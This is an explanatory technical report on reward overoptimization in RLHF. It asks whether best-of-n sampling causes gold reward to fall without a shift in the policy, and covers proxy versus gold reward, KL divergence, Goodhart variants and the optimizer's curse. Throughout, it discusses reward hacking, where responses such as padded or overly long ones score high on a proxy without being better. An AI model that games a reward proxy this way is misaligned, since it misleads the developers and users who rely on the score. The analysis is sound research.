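# Whether reward overoptimization occurs without a shift in the policy's distribution

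## Best-of-n sampling, proxy reward and gold reward

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and sampling one. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it on example responses that people wrote. Neither step provides direct information about which of two fluent responses a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that information. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions to optimize the language model's responses.

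A reward model scores the responses of a language model, which is called the policy. The initial policy is the language model before any optimization against the reward model. Reward overoptimization occurs when, under enough optimization, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. A common explanation is that training moves the policy towards kinds of response that the reward model never learned to judge. Researchers can test that explanation with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and only picks among the responses it already gives.

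### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In an example it gives from a public dataset, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that politics can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The person preferred the second response. The training data contain the question, the two responses and the person's choice.

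For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarize and added a small output layer that produces a single number. They then trained the model to give the higher number to the summary people preferred.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

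P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.31 when that probability is 73% and 1.31 when it is 27%.

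The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The choice of zero point is therefore a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, while others set zero at the initial policy's average score.

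### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the reward model's score, which stands in for the response quality developers want. It differs from true quality for several reasons, some of which would remain even with unlimited data.

People can approve of things that are not good for them, or fail to notice what is wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Comparisons also do not record how strongly an evaluator prefers a response. Casper and colleagues imagine responses of type A, worth 1, whose value evaluators always recognize. Responses of type B are worth 10, but evaluators recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise take them to be worth nothing. Type A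 wins most of the comparisons, although type B is worth more on average.

Fitting the reward model is another source of error, because many scoring rules agree with the same set of choices. In the South African example, a rule that favours correct names fits the choice, but so does one that favours long responses or polite caveats. More comparisons rule out some of these rules, but seldom all. Lambert distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy can score highly on new prompts too, but the score is not quite the right measure.

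To see the difference, researchers need a second measure that nobody optimizes, called the gold reward. Human judgement is the most direct version, but it is expensive and noisy. Stiennon and colleagues counted how often people preferred a policy's summary to the human-written one. In their project, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

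A cheaper substitute for human judgment is another reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and treated the large model's score as the gold reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the learned models are smaller because real human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture. This setup makes gold reward easy to measure at any scale, but it misses any differences between the large model's judgments and those of real people.

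For mathematics and programming, a third option is to use a program that checks whether a response is correct. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses correctness as the gold reward in its tests on real responses. A correctness check is hard to fool, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers and doesn't measure anything else that makes a response good.

### Best-of-n, step by step

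Best-of-n needs a policy, a reward model and a number n.

1. Take a prompt.
2. Draw n responses to it from the initial policy, each independently of the others.
3. Compute the proxy reward of each response.
4. Return the response with the highest proxy reward, the winner, and discard the rest.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged from one prompt to the next. With n = 1 it is ordinary sampling, and a larger n means more optimization against the proxy reward. Some authors call the method reranking or rejection sampling, but Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a procedure that also fine-tunes the model on the selected responses.

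Researchers usually draw one large pool of responses per prompt and reuse it for every n. They sort the pool by proxy reward and calculate how often each response would win if they picked n at random. With a pool of four and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs; the top response wins three, the second two, the third one, and the last none. In general, the response at rank i from the bottom wins when the other n − 1 picks all come from the i − 1 responses below it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to pools of 256. Averaging the gold rewards, weighted by how often each response wins, gives the winner's expected gold reward for every n up to the pool size.

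The weights are also concentrated on a small part of the pool. Gui and colleagues calculate that at n = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of the initial policy's scores about half the time. A reward model that is accurate on the other 99% can therefore still select poor responses.

Reinforcement learning uses the same score to change the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The changed policy writes the next batch of responses, so the changes accumulate, and after many steps the policy may readily give responses that the initial policy would almost never have given. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n, by contrast, as a very local search around the initial policy. Even so, it can perform well. OpenAI reports in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained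 with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because best-of-64 could visit many more websites. But the distance from the initial policy grows slowly with n. OpenAI estimates that n would have to be about 60,000 for best-of-n to move as far from the initial policy as reinforcement learning typically did before true quality began to fall.

### A shortfall is not a decline

The word "overoptimization" is used for two different findings. Gao and colleagues define it as optimizing so much that the true objective suffers, but in the same paper they measure it by the gap between proxy and gold scores. Lambert uses it for true quality that first improves and then gets worse. The two findings need separate names because a gap can occur without true quality getting worse.

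A *shortfall* is the amount by which the winner's gold reward is lower than its proxy reward predicts. A *decline* is a fall in average gold reward as optimization increases. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* makes the same distinction in economic terms, calling the excess of proxy over gold reward "rent" and a fall in gold reward "deadweight loss".

The invented numbers below show the first without the second. Both rewards are on a common scale, with the initial policy's average at zero.

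| n | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's gold reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Gold reward rises at every step, even though the shortfall also grows. Stopping at n = 4 because the proxy reward had become too optimistic would therefore give worse responses than going on to n = 64. If n = 256 gave a proxy reward of 2.8 and a gold reward of 1.0, gold reward would have declined, and n = 64 would have been the better choice.

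Measuring a shortfall requires putting proxy and gold reward on the same scale. The size of the shortfall depends on how this is done, because the zero and units of a reward model's score are partly a matter of convention. Measuring a decline only requires comparing gold reward at two values of n.

Comparisons between reward models can also mislead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test of three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with n from 1 to 405 and a separate reward model providing the gold reward. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave the responses it selected the highest proxy rewards, but those responses had the lowest gold rewards.

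### Two explanations

The first explanation is selection. Any reward model overrates some of the initial policy's own responses. A badly overrated response is seldom among the candidates when n is small, but one probably is when n is large, and it is then selected because it has the highest score. The policy need not change for this to happen. Gui and colleagues describe declines of this kind as caused "entirely by the selection budget", meaning n, and propose reducing n as the remedy.

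The second explanation, which Casper and colleagues describe, is that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, and the policy learns to go precisely there. The reward model saw few or no responses of that kind in training, so its scores for them are close to guesswork, and optimization pushes the policy toward them because some of the guesses are high. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy strayed from its starting point, partly to keep it from producing text too different from what the reward model had seen. On this view, the usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's responses.

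Best-of-n does not perfectly separate overoptimization from distribution shift, because the initial policy may occasionally write a kind of response that the reward model never saw, and a larger n makes one more likely to turn up. The effect of optimization also depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly in a toy model with a handful of possible outputs, where the initial policy's average true reward is 0.31. With a proxy that overrates rare, bad outputs, optimization that can shift probability freely among the outputs first raises true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. With a proxy that makes its largest error on an already common output, true reward falls from the start under both free optimization and best-of-n.

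### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Both explanations are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people usually quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens:

- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it.
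- **Extremal:** selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention breaks its link to the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, causes the link to fail.

The first two require only selection, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, so either can occur in best-of-n.

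In a simple model of regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. A response with a very high score probably owes some of it to quality and some to luck, so its quality will on average be lower than the score suggests. This happens with any inexact measure, but quality need not decline as the score rises. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected gold reward keeps rising with proxy reward.

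In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate only where people observed it, or the world may behave differently at the extremes. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two types to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues give an example closer to language models, in which longer responses were always better in the training data, so the reward model scores length highly even when more text no longer helps. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason gold reward fell in their experiments. A policy does not have to change to produce a response of that length, though. If one of a thousand samples from the initial policy is far too long and has the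 highest score, best-of-n returns it.

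## What "no distribution shift" can mean

Whether best-of-n involves a distribution shift depends on which distribution is meant, so people who disagree about it can both be right. Suppose best-of-n returns the one response in a thousand that is far too long. The policy still writes such a response only about once in a thousand tries, but users may now receive one far more often. The reward model's training data may or may not include responses of that length.

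### Four separate claims

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the initial policy gives response y to prompt x, and let q(y|x) be the probability that the whole procedure, including any selection, returns y. "No distribution shift" could mean any of the following:

- The weights are unchanged. The network that writes the responses has the same parameters as before.
- There is no output shift. For every prompt and response, q(y|x) equals p(y|x).
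- There is no coverage gap. The reward model's training data include enough responses like the ones it now has to score.
- There is no drift. Among responses to the same prompt with the same proxy reward, q and p give the same mix. The returned responses may score higher overall, but those that score 2.0 are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the initial policy's responses that score 2.0.

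If there is no output shift, there is no drift, because a policy that produces every response as often as before also produces the same mix of responses at each score. Few other implications hold. Drift can occur even when the weights are unchanged, since raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, can change the mix of responses at a given score. A coverage gap is a separate matter because it depends on what the reward model's developers put in its training set.

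Under the second claim, the answer to this report's question is trivially no. Gold reward depends only on the prompt and the response, so if the outputs have the same distribution as before, their average gold reward cannot fall. It is more useful to ask whether gold reward can fall without a change in the weights, without a coverage gap, or without drift.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use "coverage" differently, to mean how much probability the initial policy gives to the responses that an optimized policy would favour. A policy may write excellent responses fairly often, and so have good coverage in this sense, while the reward model's training set contains almost none of them.

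### How much more likely best-of-n makes a response

Rank the initial policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be a response's quantile, meaning the share of responses that score no higher. Assume for now that no two responses have the same score. If a response at quantile u is among the n candidates, it wins when the other n − 1 all score lower. Each of them does so with probability u, independently of the others, so the response wins with probability u^(n−1). It could have been any one of the n draws, which gives

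q(y|x) = p(y|x) × n u^(n−1).

The factor n u^(n−1) is the density ratio of best-of-n. At n = 64 it is about 34 for a response at the 99th percentile and about 0.08 for one at the 90th. For a median response it is less than 10^−17, so best-of-64 practically never returns one. Responses above roughly the 93.6th percentile, where the factor equals 1, become more likely, and all others become less likely.

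Because u is at most 1, best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the initial policy. A response that the initial policy would never write (p = 0) therefore still has probability zero. The same limit applies to any kind of response. If one response in a thousand is far too long, 64 candidates have a 6.2% chance of including at least one, so best-of-64 cannot return one more often than that, however much the reward model overrates length. With 1,000 candidates, the limit is 63%.

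### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Researchers usually report the size of an output shift as a KL divergence. It is the average, over the returned responses, of the logarithm of q/p. For best-of-n that logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, so the only missing quantity is the average of log u for a winner. The winner's quantile is below u when all n candidates are, which has probability u^n. The winner's quantile raised to the power n is therefore equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of such a number averages −1, so log u averages −1/n, and

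KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Largest possible increase in a response's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 64 times | 3.17 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 5.91 | 0.99 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 times | 10.0 | 0.9998 |

A comparison from OpenAI makes these values more concrete. If someone samples repeatedly and keeps the first response that belongs to a chosen set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the set's probability. A shift of 3.17 nats therefore corresponds to accepting one response in 24, and a shift of 10 nats to accepting one in 22,000.

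The last column uses a formula from *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of responses. At n = 64, the top 6.4% of the initial policy's responses account for 98.5% of the responses that best-of-64 selects, a difference of 92 percentage points. By this measure, best-of-64 changes the outputs almost completely without changing any weights.

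*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula for best-of-n, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring response with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit as n increases.

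The formula fails in that example because the candidates repeat one another. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely response, so it is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. At n = 64, a δ of one in a million keeps the error under 0.01 nats. At n = 60,000, the same accuracy requires a δ of about one in a trillion. Prompts that call for long free-form answers may well meet that condition, but yes-or-no questions and prompts that often produce the same stock refusal do not.

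Tied scores also reduce the divergence. If a scorer can only pass or fail a response and it passes a quarter of them, selection can at most return a random passing response, so the divergence cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, for any n. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives a density ratio corrected for ties, assuming that best-of-n breaks them at random.

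### Score-only reweighting

The density ratio n u^(n−1) depends on a response only through its quantile u, which depends only on the prompt and the proxy reward. Best-of-n therefore changes the likelihood of any two responses with the same prompt and score by the same factor, however else they differ. This is score-only reweighting, so best-of-n causes no drift at any n.

What users receive can change a lot without drift. Suppose a reward model gives only two scores, and that 90% of the initial policy's responses score 1 and 10% score 2. Padding (needless extra text) occurs in 10% of the responses that score 1 and 40% of those that score 2, so 13% of the initial policy's responses are padded overall. Best-of-16 returns a response that scores 2 if at least one of the 16 samples does, which happens 81% of the time, so 34% of the responses it returns are padded. Padding is now more than twice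 as common, but it still occurs in 10% of the returned responses that score 1 and 40% of those that score 2.

Choi and colleagues point out that reweighting responses by proxy score alone does not change the distribution of gold reward at each score. The relationship between proxy and gold reward measured on the initial policy's responses therefore also holds for best-of-n winners. If gold reward declines under best-of-n, the high-scoring responses must already have been worse than some lower-scoring ones before selection.

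Pooling prompts can create a false appearance of drift. A score of 2.0 may be near the top for a hard prompt and mediocre for an easy one. Best-of-n then returns responses scoring 2.0 more often on the hard prompt and less often on the easy one, so the pooled mix of responses at that score changes even though the mix within each prompt does not. Comparing responses at the same within-prompt quantile u avoids the problem, because best-of-n scales their frequency by the same factor, n u^(n−1), for every prompt.

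Reinforcement learning has the same property in its ideal form. The usual objective is to maximize the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, where β sets the price of moving away. If r(x,y) is the proxy reward, the best possible policy is

q*(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why, replace r in the objective using this equation. The objective for any policy q then becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of q from q*. The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest, at zero, when q equals q*.

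With β = 0.5, one extra point of proxy reward makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to other responses. Responses with equal scores are again multiplied by equal factors, so the ideal optimum causes no drift among them. Policies of this form also give zero probability to anything the original model never produces, as Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) note in *Steered Not Stirred*. Actual training reaches the optimum only approximately.

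Best-of-n and the ideal reinforcement learning policy differ in how strongly they favour a high score. Best-of-n uses only ranks, so the top candidate wins whether it leads the second by 0.1 points or by 10. Under the exponential rule with β = 1, a lead of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 1.1, and a lead of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. One extreme scoring error can therefore matter far more to the ideal reinforcement learning policy than to best-of-n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for a fixed prompt, the two methods give identical results only if the scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it.

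Soft best-of-n, which Aminian and colleagues analyse, lies between the two. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to an exponential of their scores, so it is also score-only reweighting.

KL divergence alone cannot show whether drift has occurred. Gao and colleagues observe that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. For each prompt, the KL divergence is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the divergence between the old and new distributions of scores. The second is the divergence between the old and new mixes of responses at a given score, averaged over the scores of the returned responses. Under score-only reweighting, the second part is zero. If a trained policy is 3 nats from its starting point, all of that divergence might be in the first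 part, as with best-of-n, or most of it might be in the second.

### Four hard cases

The verdicts below apply the four claims to cases in which "no distribution shift" is most ambiguous.

| Case | Weights changed? | Output shift? | Coverage gap? | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 64, reward model trained on the same policy's samples | No | Yes, up to 3.17 nats | Not in general | No |
| n = 60,000, a few training samples per prompt | No | Yes, up to 10.0 nats | Probably | No |
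| n = 1, reward model trained on other models' outputs | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Policy trained to imitate best-of-64 | Yes | Yes, up to 3.17 nats if exact | As for best-of-64 if exact | None if exact |

Gao and colleagues provide a real example of the first case. Their 100,000 labelled pairs came from the policy itself, and they held back a tenth for testing, which left 90,000 pairs, or 180,000 responses. If these rank like fresh samples, about 1,800 of them are in the top 1% for their own prompts, where about half the winners at n = 64 come from. There are few such examples for any single prompt, but a reward model learns from all prompts together, and 1,800 examples are more than "little or no" data. If gold reward declined in this setting, neither drift nor an obvious coverage gap could explain it.

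At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, a typical winner outranks all but about one in 87,000 of the initial policy's responses to its prompt. Among 180,000 training responses, only about two would rank that high. The reward model's training data therefore hardly cover the part of the distribution where the winners fall, even though the data and the candidates come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues favour an extremal Goodhart explanation, in which samples leave the reward model's training distribution. Because the same policy generated the training responses and every winner, that explanation can be true here only in the sense that the training data are too sparse near the top.

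The answer on coverage is still only "probably", because u measures where a response ranks, not how unusual its text is. A response might have the best of 60,000 scores because it combines many ordinary virtues, each common in the training data, or because it has some oddity that the training data never included. We can't tell which from n, so someone has to read the winning responses or measure their gold reward.

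In the third case, the coverage gap exists before any optimization. Developers often score their own policy's outputs with a reward model that someone else trained on the outputs of other language models. The reward model may not be as accurate on the policy's outputs as on those it was trained on. For this reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports each reward model's accuracy separately on samples from the initial policy and on responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

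Some evidence suggests that a reward model's scores depend partly on which model wrote the outputs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that they slightly favor outputs from their own base model, the language model they were built from. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also ranked Tulu's outputs higher than reward models trained on another dataset did. In best-of-n, all n candidates come from one policy, so a bias that adds the same bonus to each of them does not affect which one is chosen. The bias is harmful only if it changes the candidates' order.

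At n = 1 there is no selection, so the reward model's scores cannot lower gold reward, however unreliable the coverage gap makes them. From n = 2 onward, the scores determine which sample is selected, so a coverage gap could lower gold reward with no drift and no change in the weights. An experiment that uses a borrowed reward model therefore cannot show that overoptimization happens without a coverage gap, even if it never trains the policy.

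The last case involves training without the drift that usually accompanies it. Best-of-n generates n responses to return one, so developers sometimes save compute by training a policy to produce in a single attempt what best-of-n would have selected. Beirami and colleagues mention Llama 2, whose developers fine-tuned it on best-of-n outputs, and several later methods that imitate best-of-n. An exact imitation has different weights from the initial policy but the same output distribution as best-of-n, and therefore the same KL divergence from the initial policy.

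Exact imitation would also remove the practical limit on n. A response that beats one sample from the initial policy with probability u beats the best of 64 samples with probability u^64. Applying best-of-64 to a policy that perfectly imitates best-of-64 is therefore equivalent to best-of-4,096 on the initial policy, and a third round is equivalent to best-of-262,144. After the third round, the KL divergence from the initial policy is 11.5 nats, which is more than best-of-60,000 can reach. The result is still score-only reweighting as long as the reward model stays the same.

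In practice, the new policy does not imitate the winners exactly. If winners are longer on average, it may learn to write longer responses in general, even when the extra length doesn't raise the score. Responses at a given score would then be longer than before, which is drift. One way to detect drift is to compare the average gold rewards of responses from both policies that have the same prompt and the same proxy reward. A difference larger than sampling error shows drift, but equal averages do not rule it out.

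## How picking the top score creates a gap between proxy and gold reward

Best-of-n does not change the mix of responses at each proxy score, so any gap between a selected response's proxy and gold reward must already exist among the initial policy's responses with that score. Random error in the scores is enough to produce such a gap, and decision analysts explained why long before language models had reward models.

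### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each option's estimate is right on average.

In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, all of it error. The highest estimate averages 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

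Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The estimate for w is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of w is at most that of b, so w is overestimated by at least as much as b. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the overestimate of b averages zero, and the overestimate of w therefore averages zero or more.

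Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one item, whereas in best-of-n one reward model estimates the value of many responses. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, stresses that taking the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice available. The mistake is to expect its actual value to be as high as the estimate.

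Differences between the options' true values weaken the curse. When the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the best option gets the top score 73% of the time and the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the original paper's figure of 0.22 for this overestimate to a simulation error.

Picking the top score creates a gap between proxy and gold reward only through errors that differ between responses to the same prompt. An error they all share, such as a bonus that the reward model gives to every response, doesn't affect which one is picked.

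### Proxy reward as gold reward plus noise

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simple model of regressional Goodhart, in which a response's proxy reward is its gold reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, then among responses whose score is c,

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The left side is the average gold reward of responses that score exactly c. On the right, E[X] is the average gold reward of all responses to the prompt, which is the best prediction for a response without a score. The bracket is how far c is from the average score. The fraction, called the reliability and written λ below, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The prediction moves from E[X] by the full distance in the bracket if the scores have no noise (λ = 1), and stays at E[X] if they carry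 no information (λ = 0).

The proof uses the fact that when two variables are jointly normal, the average of the first given the second is a linear function of the second, with slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the second. The covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X) because Z is independent of X. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range.

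Suppose gold reward and noise are both standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, a standard deviation of 1.41 and a reliability of one half. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winner's proxy reward at n = 100 averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. On average, half of that, 1.77, is gold reward and the other half is noise.

| n | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's gold reward | Shortfall | Gold reward with a perfect scorer |
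|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Noise also raises the number of candidates needed to reach a given gold reward, as the last column shows. A perfect scorer would reach 1.77 with only 16 candidates, while the noisy one needs 100.

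For other amounts of noise, *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the average shortfall as √Var(Z) × (1 − λ) times the expected highest of n standard normal draws. If the noise variance stays at 1 and n is 100, the shortfall is 2.51 when all responses to a prompt are equally good, 1.77 in the example above, and 1.12 when gold reward has a standard deviation of 2. The shortfall therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because if a policy's responses to a prompt are nearly all of the same quality, the reward model selects mostly on noise.

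Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each language model proposed four rewrites at a time, and the winner was the one that scored highest on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang then measured its true quality on other questions. With 16 selection questions, the winner's true advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its advantage on those questions, depending on the setting. Across all settings and set sizes, the normal formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points. It overestimated the share where the rewrites' true effects were heavy-tailed.

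The noise in that study came from using few questions, so a new set of questions gives new errors. A reward model typically makes the same error each time it scores the same response, and it probably makes similar errors on similar responses. Independent noise is therefore a stronger assumption for reward models than for Hu and Tang's tests.

### Why this noise never causes a decline

Gold reward rises in every row of the table because the slope λ is positive, so a higher score predicts a higher gold reward, and the winner's average score keeps growing with n. In this model, the rise never stops, but it slows. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.69, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.43. A very noisy reward model makes the rise smaller but cannot reverse it.

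The result does not depend on gold reward being normal. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, on genetic studies, describes a result called Tweedie's formula. If the noise is normal with variance 1 and p(z) is the density of scores at z, the average true value at that score is

E[X | z] = z + (d/dz) log p(z),

whatever the distribution of true values. Among high scores the density usually falls as z rises, so the second term is negative and the formula corrects the score downwards. The slope of E[X | z] turns out to equal the variance of the true values among items that score z. A variance cannot be negative, so average gold reward never falls as the score rises.

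Independent normal noise thus makes gold reward fall short of proxy reward, but never makes it decline. Gold reward did decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that either the noise violated these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. Noise with heavier tails, for example, can make gold reward decline.

### When the proxy is calibrated

The optimizer's curse affects estimates that are right on average for options with a given true value. Someone choosing between options knows the estimates but not the true values. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning" in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the subject. They recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about the options, so that the revised estimate is right on average given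 the evidence.

For a reward model, the equivalent condition is that, for each prompt, the initial policy's responses with a given proxy score have an average gold reward equal to that score. Responses that score 2.0, for example, must have an average gold reward of 2.0. Best-of-n keeps the mix of responses at each score, so winners that score 2.0 also have an average gold reward of 2.0. Because this holds at every score, the winner's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward at every n. The average gold reward also cannot decline as n grows, because the winner's average proxy reward cannot fall.

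In the normal example, halving every score calibrates the proxy. At n = 100, the winner's proxy reward then averages 1.77, the same as its average gold reward. But halving the scores does not change their order, so best-of-n returns the same responses as before and users are no better off.

Correcting the scores can improve the choice when some are more reliable than others. Another reader of the same introduction imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine labels is the true number plus a large random error, and the highest is 60, but each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins. A proper correction would lower the 60 to below 50, making the box with the exact label the better choice.

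Some reward model errors create no shortfall to begin with. Suppose a reward model cannot detect whether a response's citations are real, but scores everything else correctly and gives each response credit for the average citation. If real citations are equally common at every score, the top-scoring response is no more likely than any other to have fake ones. The reward model will mis-score many individual responses, but the top-scoring response's gold reward will, on average, equal its proxy reward. Here gold reward equals proxy reward plus independent noise, which is the reverse of Gao and colleagues' model.

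Calibration has to hold within each prompt. Suppose that two prompts are equally common and that the reward model gives only scores of 0 and 9. On prompt A, 10% of the initial policy's responses score 9, but every response is worth 0. On prompt B, 90% score 9 and are worth 10, while the rest score 0 and are worth 0. Across both prompts, 90% of the responses that score 9 come from prompt B, so responses that score 9 are worth 9 on average, and those that score 0 are worth 0. Averaged over prompts, the reward model looks perfectly calibrated.

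At n = 1, proxy and gold reward both average 4.5. Best-of-16 finds a response with a proxy score of 9 on prompt A 81% of the time, and on prompt B almost always. The selected responses now average 8.2 in proxy reward but only 5.0 in gold reward, a shortfall of 3.2. Selection raises prompt A's share of the returned responses that score 9 from 10% to 45%, and on prompt A a proxy score of 9 gives no information about gold reward.

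Rescaling all the scores would not solve this problem. Gao and colleagues multiplied each reward model's scores by a constant to fit the gold model's preferences on validation data. One constant can correct scores that are too spread out overall, but not a reward model whose reliability varies from prompt to prompt. A full correction also requires knowing how true quality and the errors are distributed, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get that information.

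### Does accuracy predict overoptimization?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it prefers the better of two responses. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives what accuracy should predict if gold reward and noise are independent and normal. The reward model ranks a pair wrongly when the difference in noise is larger than the difference in gold reward and has the opposite sign. How often this happens depends only on the reliability λ.

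Wen and colleagues measure the degree of overoptimization as expected gold reward divided by expected proxy reward, with both averaging zero under the initial policy. By the regressional identity this ratio is also λ, so a lower value means more overoptimization. They computed the link with accuracy numerically, but a standard result about pairs of normal variables gives it exactly:

λ = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

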